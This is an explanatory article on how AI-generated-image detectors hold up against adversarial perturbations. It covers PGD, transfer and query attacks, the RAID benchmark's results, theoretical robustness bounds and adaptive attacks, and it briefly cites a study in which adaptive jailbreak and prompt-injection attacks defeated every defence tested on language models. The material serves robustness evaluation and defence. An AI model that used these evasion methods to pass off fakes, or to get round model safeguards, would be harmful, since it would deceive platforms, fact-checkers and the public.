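# How robust detectors are at the strongest perturbation levels, and whether adaptive attacks can be defeated

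## Detectors, perturbation budgets and attacks: the basic terms

An AI-image detector is a model that scores how likely an image is to come from an image generator rather than a camera. Social networks can use one to screen profile portraits, and fact-checkers can use one to check news photographs. Someone who wants a generated picture to pass as real can alter its pixels slightly, in a pattern computed to make the detector err. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a detector robust if adversarial examples against it are hard to find.

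Some papers that introduce a new detector also test it on adversarial images. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), for instance, introduces DTS-Det, which combines fine-grained texture patterns with features that describe an image's content. The paper's robustness tests include 1,000 adversarial images sampled from RAID, a public benchmark of ready-made attacks at three strengths (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). If such a paper reports that its detector still works at the strongest level, the meaning of that result depends on what the level limits, what the attacker knew about the detector, whether anyone designed the attack specifically for this detector, and how the reported metric behaves when a detector fails.

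### Three kinds of detector

The main subject here is AI-image detectors, most of which are neural networks trained on real and generated pictures. A common recent design adds a small classifier to a large pretrained vision model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. A few detectors need no training. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) attacks detectors of this kind that pass a picture through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses the picture and rebuilds it. These detectors treat the picture as generated if the rebuilt copy is very close to the original.

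An adversarial-input detector flags inputs that someone altered to fool another model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten of these detectors. Some used a second neural network to separate natural images from altered ones, while others relied on statistical tests or on blurring the input. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten once they tailored an attack to each one. An adversarial-input detector should pass an unaltered AI-generated image and flag a photograph altered to fool the guarded model, so good results for these detectors don't show how well any detector identifies AI-generated images.

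An object detector finds and labels things in an image, such as people or cars. Attacks on it can use physical objects. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes clothes with a printed texture that defeated an undefended model about 96% of the time in the physical world, and nine defended models more than 64% of the time.

### Scores and thresholds

An AI-image detector gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the image is more likely to be generated. The user picks a threshold and flags every image that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes.

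A detector can have poor accuracy simply because its threshold is badly set. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, used a threshold of 0.5 for the academic detectors they tested, but the company behind HIVE, a commercial detector, suggests 0.9. Training-free detectors come with no threshold, and Demchenko and colleagues point out that these detectors' scores shift from one dataset to the next.

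### The perturbation budget

A digital colour image usually stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any one of these values. At ε = 32/255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 88 to 152. At ε = 8/255, the range is 112 to 128. A value of 10 can rise to 42 at the larger budget but can fall only to 0, the minimum.

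In symbols, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the whole image. No single value may change by more than ε, but any number of values may change, so all 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image can move by the full ε at once. Other rules instead limit the number of changed values or the Euclidean distance between the two images. A result under one rule does not automatically hold under another.

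Real attackers need not stay within a perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but they defend using a budget because it makes a robustness claim precise enough to refute. They also argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, though a model that withstands those changes may still fail against such an attacker.

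To measure how visible a change is, which a budget doesn't do, researchers compare the altered image with the original using measures such as SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM (structural similarity), the older of the two, uses a fairly simple formula to compare brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch; a value of 1 means the images are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) was introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). It feeds both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs, then adds up the differences between the network's internal responses at several layers, using learned weights. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on a large set of human similarity judgements, and a value of 0 means no difference. Some detectors also use LPIPS; *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and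 Fischer, 2024) uses it to compare a picture with its rebuilt copy.

Two attacks with the same budget can score quite differently on these measures. At ε = 8/255, Mavali and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.093 and an SSIM of 0.917 for a basic attack, and 0.161 and 0.871 for a stronger attack that randomly transforms the image in every round. Even a low LPIPS doesn't prove that people would miss the change, as Eddoubi and colleagues note about their own images.

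### How PGD finds a damaging change

Random noise within the budget usually does little harm. The attacker has to search for a harmful pattern, and the usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put on a systematic footing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer becomes more wrong. It then works like this:

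1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the detector's answer more wrong.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the 0–255 scale, then return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

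One round, as a formula, is

x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ),

where x′ is the current image, y the correct answer, L the loss, α the step size, and Proj the pulling-back in step 4. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative; hence the name.)

For the 32/255 level, Eddoubi and colleagues used ten rounds and a step of 0.03, or about 7.65 on the 255 scale. If every round pushes the pixel value of 120 from the earlier example upward, it passes 127, 135, 142 and 150 in the first four rounds. The fifth would take it to 158, but the projection stops it at 152, where it stays as long as the upward push continues.

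Mądry and colleagues tested PGD's search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss for each image was nearly the same every time, and they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. PGD works only while the gradients are informative, however. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can scramble the gradients so that PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

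An alternative is to drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest change that succeeds. The result is a distance, and a larger distance means a more robust model.

### What the attacker has

PGD requires gradients, which an attacker can compute only for a model whose weights they have. A white-box attack uses the target's own architecture, weights and gradients.

An attacker without the target's weights can run PGD on a surrogate, a different detector that does the same job, and then try the resulting image on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because an adversarial example for one model often fools another, even when, as Carlini and Wagner note, the two models had completely different training. Images made by attacking several surrogates at once tend to transfer better, and the RAID images come from an attack on seven detectors together.

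An attacker may also be allowed to query the target, which means submitting images and reading the scores it returns. The attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly noisy copies of an image and tracking how the score changes. Mavali and colleagues capped their query attack at 500 queries, and it was among the weakest attacks they tried. They attribute this partly to the cap, so the result is poor evidence that queries are harmless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object in general to artificial limits on an attacker's computing effort. They argue that if the same attack breaks two defences, the one that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust.

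Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, so a developer can't rely on keeping the detector secret. Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, only something small and replaceable, like a key, may stay hidden. Athalye and colleagues say a convincing test should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. The access labels fit training-free detectors badly because, as Demchenko and colleagues observe, someone who generated a picture already has the autoencoder that will best rebuild it, and so has close to white-box access from the start.

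A detector that survives every white-box attack at a given budget also survives transfer and query attacks at that budget. The reverse does not hold, since a detector that keeps its score against transferred images at 32/255 may still lose most of it at 8/255 once the attacker has its weights.

### AUROC, and why 0 is worse than 0.5

Because thresholds cause problems, most papers in this field report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. For example, three real and three fake images form nine real–fake pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the fake scores higher.

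| Situation | Scores of real images | Scores of fakes | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Attack on the fakes | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.35 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |
| Attack on both | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.35 | 0 of 9 | 0.00 |

A detector that assigned scores at random would get an AUROC of about 0.5. At 0, the detector rates every fake as more likely to be genuine than every real photograph, so a user who trusts the scores will accept fakes and reject real photographs. Flipping the scores would fix this only if the user knew that every image had been attacked, because the detector still ranks unaltered images correctly and the attacked ones aren't labelled. The table also shows why it matters which images the attacker altered. Eddoubi and colleagues perturb both real and fake images,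 while Demchenko and colleagues perturb only the fakes, so the AUROCs in the two papers are not directly comparable.

A detector can rank real and fake images almost entirely in the wrong order and still have an accuracy not far below 50%. In one test by Mavali and colleagues, images went through a transfer attack and then through shrinking and JPEG compression, as on a social network. One detector had an accuracy of 41.5% but an AUROC of 0.012. Its accuracy stayed near chance because most images scored on the same side of the 0.5 threshold.

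RAID's attack success rate is the percentage of the clean AUROC that the attack removes:

attack success rate = 100 × (clean AUROC − attacked AUROC) / clean AUROC.

In the toy set, the attack success rate is 75% for the attack on the fakes and 100% for the attack on both. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which would correspond to a rate of about 44%, so any higher rate means the detector is worse than chance. Other work uses the term differently. Athalye and colleagues use it for the share of images that the attack pushes into a class the attacker chose, and work on object detectors generally uses it to count missed objects. Mavali and colleagues report the RAID formula as the "AUROC drop ratio" and don't use the term "attack success rate".

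### Catching fakes at a 5% false alarm rate

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no platform would tolerate. The true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate (TPR@5%FPR) is the share of fakes that a detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of real images.

An attacked detector can look weakened but usable by its AUROC even when its true positive rate at a low false alarm rate has fallen much further. When Mavali and colleagues attacked HIVE on 200 images, its AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, while its true positive rate at 5% false alarms fell from 99% to 30%.

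Even a 5% false positive rate is high when most images are genuine. At that rate, the four academic detectors in the same study caught about 60% of clean fakes. If a platform receives 10,000 images, 100 of them generated, such a detector flags about 60 fakes and 495 genuine pictures.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs, with knowledge of a particular finished defence, to defeat every part of it. The attacker may use any method within the stated limits on budget and access. Nobody designed the RAID images to defeat DTS-Det, so a good score on them shows only that it withstands a non-adaptive attack. A defence can also fail after its own authors have tested it against attacks they call adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come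 with an adaptive evaluation.

### Where the problem first appeared

Carlini and Farid (2020) published the first such attacks on AI-image detectors in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. In one attack, they used the AI-generated portrait of a fictitious candidate for the US Congress whose account Twitter had verified. A leading detector rated the portrait 87% likely to be fake, but 99% likely to be real after they added a perturbation that viewers could not see.

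Carlini and Farid mainly attacked a classifier trained on real photographs and images from a single generator, ProGAN. It detected images from many generators it had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.95, and was robust to blurring and compression. With full access to the classifier, they flipped the lowest bit of pixel values, a change of 1/255, and the AUROC fell to 0.0005. Flipping that bit in 1% of the pixels made the classifier label half of the fakes as real.

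They then simulated an attacker who had never seen the classifier. They trained a simpler and noticeably worse detector, attacked it, and ran the altered images through the original classifier, whose AUROC dropped to 0.22. They added that an attacker might need less effort than this, because someone who keeps uploading different generated portraits to a detector that catches 90% of fakes will get one through after ten tries on average.

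These figures are dated because the classifier was trained on images from a type of generator that diffusion models have since largely replaced, and detector design has also changed. Still, both attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, an eighth of the smallest budget in RAID.

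## Raising the perturbation budget and reading the results

Testing a detector at a single budget can't show whether it weakens gradually or had already failed at a much smaller change. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting performance over a range of budgets that extends until the attack succeeds completely. Any change allowed at a budget of 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a well-run attack never gets weaker as the budget ε grows. If the plot seems to show a detector recovering at a larger budget, the attack was badly tuned.

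For each point on the curve, a tester should report the score on unaltered images, the score on images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation, whether the attack altered real images as well as fakes, and how much the altered images differ from the originals. The latest version of RAID (2026) covers all of these.

### RAID's images, detectors and attacks

Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 real images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and gave their captions to four open text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF. This produced 19,200 generated images, for a total of 24,000 source images including the real ones. Each generated image has the same file format and compression strength as the real image it came from, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising compression. All the images are 256 × 256 crops.

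Four-fifths of the images are generated, so a detector that flags every image reaches 80% accuracy. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of generated images. Mavali and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on 1,500 images, half of them real.

The attack uses seven detectors. Three are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Two of these are versions of ResNet-50, and the third is a ConvNeXt, a newer design. Three other detectors rely on CLIP, and the seventh scores patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

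Several of these detectors, as published, did badly on the clean images. One ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven on images from the same source, which raised that detector's AUROC to 0.99. They kept the published weights of the other three so that the seven would not all share the same training data.

The attack runs PGD on the average of the seven detectors' losses, pushing generated images towards "real" and real images towards "generated". RAID contains 216,000 adversarial images, made with three attacks at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The main results come from PGD. The other two attacks are APGD, which adjusts its own step size, and CWA (the common weakness attack), which searches for changes that work across many models.

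### Results with and without the target's weights

Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each detector first using its own weights, then using only the other six detectors, as an outsider would. The table gives the AUROC on 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each generator.

| Target detector | Own weights, 8/255 | Other six, 8/255 | Other six, 16/255 | Other six, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
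| ResNet-50 without early downsampling | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, final features | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, intermediate layers | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, trained on reconstructed images | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Patch-based ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

An attacker with the target's weights can almost completely reverse the ranking of real and fake images at the smallest budget. An attacker without the weights does less damage, but every detector's AUROC is already below 0.5 at 8/255. The held-out attack's success rate, measured as the share of clean AUROC it removed, was 48.3–93.6% at 8/255, 54.7–97.6% at 16/255 and 61.5–98.6% at 32/255. The patch-based detector lost the least at each budget.

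One white-box result fails the check on the curve. The AUROC of the CLIP detector with intermediate layers rose from 0.03 to 0.05 and then 0.07 as the budget grew. At 32/255, images computed without this detector's weights lowered its AUROC to 0.01, a stronger effect than that of images computed with them. Carlini and colleagues treat either pattern as a sign that the attack needs fixing. A likely cause is that Eddoubi and colleagues limited PGD to ten rounds. They chose this limit because longer attacks tend to overfit the surrogates and transfer less well, which is sensible for a transfer benchmark but can leave a white-box attack unfinished. The detector's true worst case at 32/255 is an AUROC of 0.01 or lower.

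How much the success rate rises with the perturbation budget also depends on the attack. Averaged over the seven held-out detectors, PGD's success rate climbed from 70.6% at 8/255 to 88.7% at 32/255, while CWA's rose only from 85.7% to 89.5%. On the plain ResNet-50 at 8/255, PGD removed 53.8% of the AUROC and CWA removed 93.7%. Much of the apparent resistance at the smallest budget therefore came from PGD's weakness there. But no attack was best everywhere. At 32/255, CWA did worse than PGD on the CLIP detector with final features (70.9% against 88.9%).

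The attack's step size matters too. In trials at 8/255, PGD with a step of 0.01 removed 64.8% of the AUROC on average, but a step of 0.05, which is larger than the whole budget, removed only 40.1%.

### The noise control

Any change to an image may worsen a detector's performance, so a tester needs to know how much of the drop comes from the attack's chosen pattern. For comparison, Eddoubi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε, clipped to ±ε. Across the three budgets, the noise reduced AUROC by 9.8–15.9%, while the attack reduced it by 64.8–86.8%.

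This control is a little lenient because the typical size of the noise after the cut-off is about 0.72ε, while the attack may move every value by the full ε. Randomly moving each value up or down by exactly ε would be a stricter comparison, but it is unlikely to close a gap this wide. The noise figures are averages over the seven ensemble detectors, so anyone testing a new detector has to run the control again on it.

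The attack also worked on images from eleven more text-to-image models, including Kandinsky 3 and PixArt-α. At 8/255, the held-out attack removed between 39.5% and 91.9% of the AUROC, depending on the detector.

### Why attacks transfer within architecture families

RAID also tested images computed against one detector on the others. At 16/255, images made against any CLIP-based detector removed at least 77.6% of the AUROC of the other two, but at most 5.5% of the AUROC of the two ResNet-50 detectors. Images made against either ResNet-50 removed more than 90% of the other's AUROC, but less than 10% from two of the three CLIP-based detectors.

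De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*. They attacked four CNN-based and four CLIP-based detectors and split the adversarial patterns into frequencies. High frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual changes over larger areas. Most of the energy was at medium-high frequencies in the patterns against the CNNs and at medium-low frequencies in the patterns against the CLIP-based detectors.

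PGD finds changes that the surrogate responds to. If the target makes little use of the frequency band where those changes lie, they barely affect its score. De Rosa and colleagues checked this by filtering out fine detail in images. A CLIP-based detector did best with a filter that removed detail that a comparable CNN still needed.

Architecture labels are only a rough guide to whether attacks transfer, however. In the same study, attacks transferred easily between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt detectors whose first layer keeps the image at full resolution, but not from those detectors to a ResNet-50 whose first layer shrinks it. In RAID, attacks transferred almost perfectly between a similar pair of ResNet-50 detectors. The two studies measured perturbation size differently and used different training images, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

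An attacker who attacks several detectors at once doesn't have to guess which family the target belongs to. At 16/255, RAID's held-out ensemble removed 73.5% and 87.0% of the AUROC of the two ResNet-50 detectors, which attacks on a single CLIP-based detector had barely lowered. But when one ResNet-50 was the target, the ensemble still included the other, and for each CLIP-based target it included two similar detectors. The held-out figures therefore apply to an attacker who already has a model similar to the target.

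### Detectors that took no part in building RAID

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the finished images on nine detectors outside the ensemble, which is a harder test for the attack. Four are simple classifiers they trained on top of existing vision models (DINOv2, its variant DINOv2-Reg, a small vision transformer and CoDE). The other five are published detectors with their original weights (AIDE, Effort, DDD, OmniAID and DDA).

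| Detector | Clean AUROC | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2-Reg | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
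| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

DDA had the best clean score and the second-worst score under attack, so clean performance is a poor guide to robustness. Seven of the nine detectors lost far less than the held-out ensemble members did. At 16/255, the four simple classifiers lost 12.6–27.7% of their AUROC, and AIDE, Effort and DDD lost 20.0–24.9%.

The attack success rate can mislead when detectors start from different clean scores. At 32/255, DDD still ranked fakes above real images somewhat better than chance and Effort did not, even though DDD lost 35.1% of its AUROC and Effort lost 30.7%. The missing noise control matters for small drops. DINOv2-Reg lost 8.9% at 8/255, and ordinary noise might have lowered its AUROC about as much.

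### Image quality at each budget

For RAID's images, the average LPIPS was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The average SSIM at the same budgets was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. Eddoubi and colleagues describe the two larger budgets as worst-case tests with clearly measurable damage.

They nonetheless recommend that other researchers report results at 16/255 and 32/255, because transfer attacks usually need larger budgets to work well. I would add 8/255, because the images at that budget are closest to what a forger would want to publish. A detector that fails only at 32/255 has a less urgent problem than DDA or OmniAID, which were already at 0.52 and 0.29 at the smallest budget.

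### Why RAID can only show weakness

RAID includes only a few of the allowed changes to each source image, and none of them targets the detector under test, so the detector's worst-case performance may be much lower than its RAID score. A small drop from the clean score therefore doesn't rule out damaging changes, though a large drop proves that they exist.

In the single-detector results at 16/255, the plain ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.94 on images made against CLIP-based detectors but 0.00 on images made against itself. If RAID had used only CLIP-based detectors, this ResNet-50 would have passed the benchmark. For this reason, Eddoubi and colleagues call the benchmark a necessary but not sufficient screen.

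RAID also needs updating as generators change. Its PGD attack requires surrogate detectors that are differentiable end to end, which limits the choice.

### The limit when an attacker may alter both classes

Carlini and colleagues point out that at a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. On the 0–255 scale, ε = 128/255 is enough to move any value to 128. If the attacker does this to both real and fake images, the detector gives them all the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. Other changes may lower the AUROC further, so no detector can do better than 0.5 against the strongest attack. If a paper reports a higher AUROC at this budget with both classes altered, its attack failed to find changes that certainly exist.

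RAID's largest budget is only a quarter of that size. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extends the argument to any budget. If a real image and a fake differ by at most 2ε at every pixel value, an attacker with a budget of ε can move each halfway toward the other. The two images are then identical, so the detector can classify at most one of them correctly.

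A researcher can find the limit for a whole collection by linking every real image to every fake within 2ε of it, then matching as many linked pairs as possible, using each image at most once. With 1,000 real images, 1,000 fakes and 100 matched pairs, at least 100 of the 2,000 answers must be wrong, an error rate of 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that some classifier achieves this minimum, though they don't give a way to train it.

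At 32/255, a matched pair can differ by at most 64 levels at each of the 196,608 values in a RAID image. Unrelated pictures almost never come that close, because a dark coat in one where the other has bright sky is enough to separate them. Bhagoji and colleagues found the same for pairs of classes in three standard collections of small images. Under a limit on each pixel value, the classes were so well separated that the bound was of little interest. This argument therefore doesn't show that detectors must fail at RAID's budgets. However, a finite sample can miss close pairs, which probably do arise when someone uses a generator to lightly retouch a real photograph.

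### The limit when an attacker may alter only the fakes

Someone who wants a generated picture to pass as real usually can't alter other people's photographs. If only the fakes change, the grey argument no longer works. Real photographs are hardly ever solid grey, so the detector can flag every solid grey image with almost no false positives.

When only the fakes are under attack, the attacker has to move them all the way to where the real images are. As a toy case, suppose every real image is a single pixel of value 100 and every fake is a single pixel of value 140. Attacking both classes requires a budget of only 20, because both can move to 120, while attacking only the fakes requires 40.

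For a whole collection, evasion is certain if the attacker can pair every fake with a different real image that differs from it by no more than ε at any pixel value. The attacker can then turn each fake into its paired real image, and no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.5. This generally isn't possible when ε is half the pixel range, because a black area in a fake can get no brighter than mid-grey and so can't match a white sky. When ε is the full range, the attacker can replace each fake with a real photograph, but doing so removes the picture they wanted to spread.

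*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) had already studied this one-sided problem for two general sources of data. Barni and Tondi define the security margin as the largest average change per sample at which a defender can still make both error rates approach zero as the amount of data grows. They prove that it equals the earth mover distance, the smallest average shift that turns one distribution of values into the other. If a generator's pixel values had a camera's distribution shifted up by four levels, the margin would be four levels. They also study limits on the largest change rather than the average.

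The theory assumes that samples are independent and that the defender looks only at how often each value occurs. Neighbouring pixels in an image depend on each other, and neural detectors use that dependence, so a detector may still succeed beyond this margin.

A tester should report both cases. RAID comes with its 24,000 original images, so anyone can score the altered fakes against unaltered real images. The direction of the error also matters. De Rosa and colleagues varied the strength of attacks that transferred between architecture families and counted the two errors separately. CNN-based detectors were vulnerable to changes that made fakes look real. CLIP-based detectors were weaker against changes that made real images look fake, but only at strengths where the damage to the image was no longer negligible. A single AUROC with both classes altered would hide this difference.

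### The bounds of Saberi and colleagues

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derive a different kind of limit, which depends on how similar real and fake images are. They start from random noise instead of a worst-case change and prove one bound for watermark detectors and one for classifiers.

The watermark bound concerns diffusion purification, in which an attacker adds Gaussian noise to an image and uses a denoising model to clean it up. The noise makes marked and unmarked images harder to tell apart, and no later processing can recover the lost information. If the average distance between the two kinds of image is small compared with the noise, any detector must miss many marked images or flag many unmarked ones. The theorem assumes that both marked and unmarked images go through the purifier.

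Moderate purification lowered the AUROC of five faint watermarks to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two watermarks that change the image more, StegaStamp and TreeRing, stayed at about 0.97. The purified images with faint watermarks had an SSIM of 0.72–0.75, lower than RAID's 0.85 at 8/255.

The bound for classifiers is the one that bears on AI-image detectors. It uses three quantities:

- W is the distance between real and fake images in the detector's internal features: pair them up so that the average distance is as small as possible, and W is that average.
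- σ is the standard deviation of random noise added to the features.
- α is the largest acceptable chance that the noise changes the detector's answer.

A detector is (σ, α)-robust if its answer stays the same with a probability of at least 1 − α. For Gaussian noise, the theorem then gives

AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2(1 − α)), where ψ = erf( W / (2√2·σ) ).

The function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so ψ is near 0 when the noise is large compared with the distance and near 1 when it is small. The proof has three steps:

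1. A detector whose answers rarely change under noise performs almost as well on noisy features as on clean ones, so a limit on its noisy performance also limits its clean performance.
2. Around each real image and its paired fake, the noise forms two overlapping clouds. On average, the overlap leaves a difference of at most ψ between the noisy real and noisy fake distributions.
3. The share of fakes that a detector flags can then exceed the share of real images that it flags by at most ψ. The largest possible area under such a curve is 1/2 + ψ − ψ²/2.

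With α = 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| W divided by σ | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| above about 2.6 | no limit |

As generators improve and W shrinks, a detector must give up either accuracy or tolerance to noise. Saberi and colleagues tested this on face-swapped video frames from the FaceForensics++ dataset. They trained detectors with increasing noise in their features, and AUROC fell as tolerance to noise rose. The result agrees with the theorem, but it comes from older face-manipulation methods and doesn't show how close current detectors are to the bound.

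The theorem is easy to over-read because its noise is random and acts on internal features, and no formula converts σ into a pixel budget. Saberi and colleagues show that small pixel changes can cause large shifts in the features of a ResNet-18, so even a modest ε may allow a large shift in features.

Gaussian noise in a 512-dimensional feature space has a length of about 23σ. If W, the average gap between paired real and fake images, equals σ, the definition requires the detector to tolerate most random shifts about 23 times as long as that gap. The theorem sets no limit on a detector that only has to withstand shifts shorter than the gap.

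A later paper, *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), disputes the premise that real and generated images become nearly identical. The bounds shrink to guessing as the difference between the two distributions goes to zero, but the paper's "likelihood-gap hypothesis" is that the difference always stays above some positive amount, so detection remains possible. This hypothesis is consistent with the mathematics of the bounds and only denies that their worst case occurs. A positive gap may also be too small to be useful. If the difference is 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 used in step 2, the best possible AUROC is still about 0.6. The hypothesis also concerns unaltered images, so it offers no protection against an attacker.

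Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, take the opposite view of the long run. They prove that if a generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. The small diffusion models they trained on 19 datasets had not reached that point, and a fine-tuned ResNet detected the output almost perfectly on most of the datasets. In a separate test on medical images, detection got easier as resolution rose from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels.

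Both retrained ResNet-50 detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on clean images from RAID's four generators, which also suggests that real and generated images differ substantially for now. Similarity between the two therefore can't explain why the same detectors fell to 0.00 at 8/255. More likely, they rely on features that an attacker can change with small perturbations.

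## Writing an attack against the detector's own defence

RAID's fixed images can show that a detector is weak but not that it is robust, so a tester who wants to estimate the worst case has to attack the detector directly, along with any defences its developers added. Developers might remove noise from each image before scoring it, average the scores of several networks, crop images at random, or reject images that a separate detector flags as adversarial. An adaptive attack targets the final output of the whole system.

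### What makes an attack adaptive

An attack can be strong without being adaptive. AutoAttack, a widely used package, runs four attacks: two versions of APGD, a search for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which used AutoAttack on 1,024 images at several perturbation budgets, attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Unlike RAID, AutoAttack computes new images for every model, but it follows the same procedure whatever the defence is.

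A white-box attacker has full access to the detector but may still ignore part of it. Suppose a detector removes noise from an image and then scores the result. An attacker with all the weights might compute gradients for the scoring network alone and add the resulting pattern to the original image. If the noise removal wipes out the pattern, the detector looks robust, even though nobody has searched for a pattern that survives the noise removal.

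Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake in a published evaluation. The defence compresses each image by keeping only the largest components of its frequency representation, then classifies the rebuilt image. Its developers made adversarial examples against the classifier alone and showed that compression neutralised them. Tramèr and colleagues programmed the compression as a differentiable layer and ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defence.

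An attack can also be adaptive without being white-box. An attacker who knows that a detector blurs its input, but doesn't have its weights, can apply the same blur to a surrogate model's input and run a transfer attack. A test report therefore needs to state what access the attacker had and which parts of the defence the attack covered.

Research on language models shows that fixed and adaptive tests can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow planted instructions, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

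### Three levels of attacker knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested their ten adversarial-input detectors at three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector guards it.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector, including all weights, and tries to fool both.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

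A detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker will also fail against better-informed attackers, and one that withstands a perfect-knowledge attacker does not need to be tested against weaker ones. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

The classifiers worked on small images from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average Euclidean distance between an original image and the altered version that fooled the model.

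Any defence should pass the zero-knowledge test, but six of the ten did much worse on it than their developers had reported. One of the six examines the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of the images from simple attacks but only 81% of those from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, and to catch that many it wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

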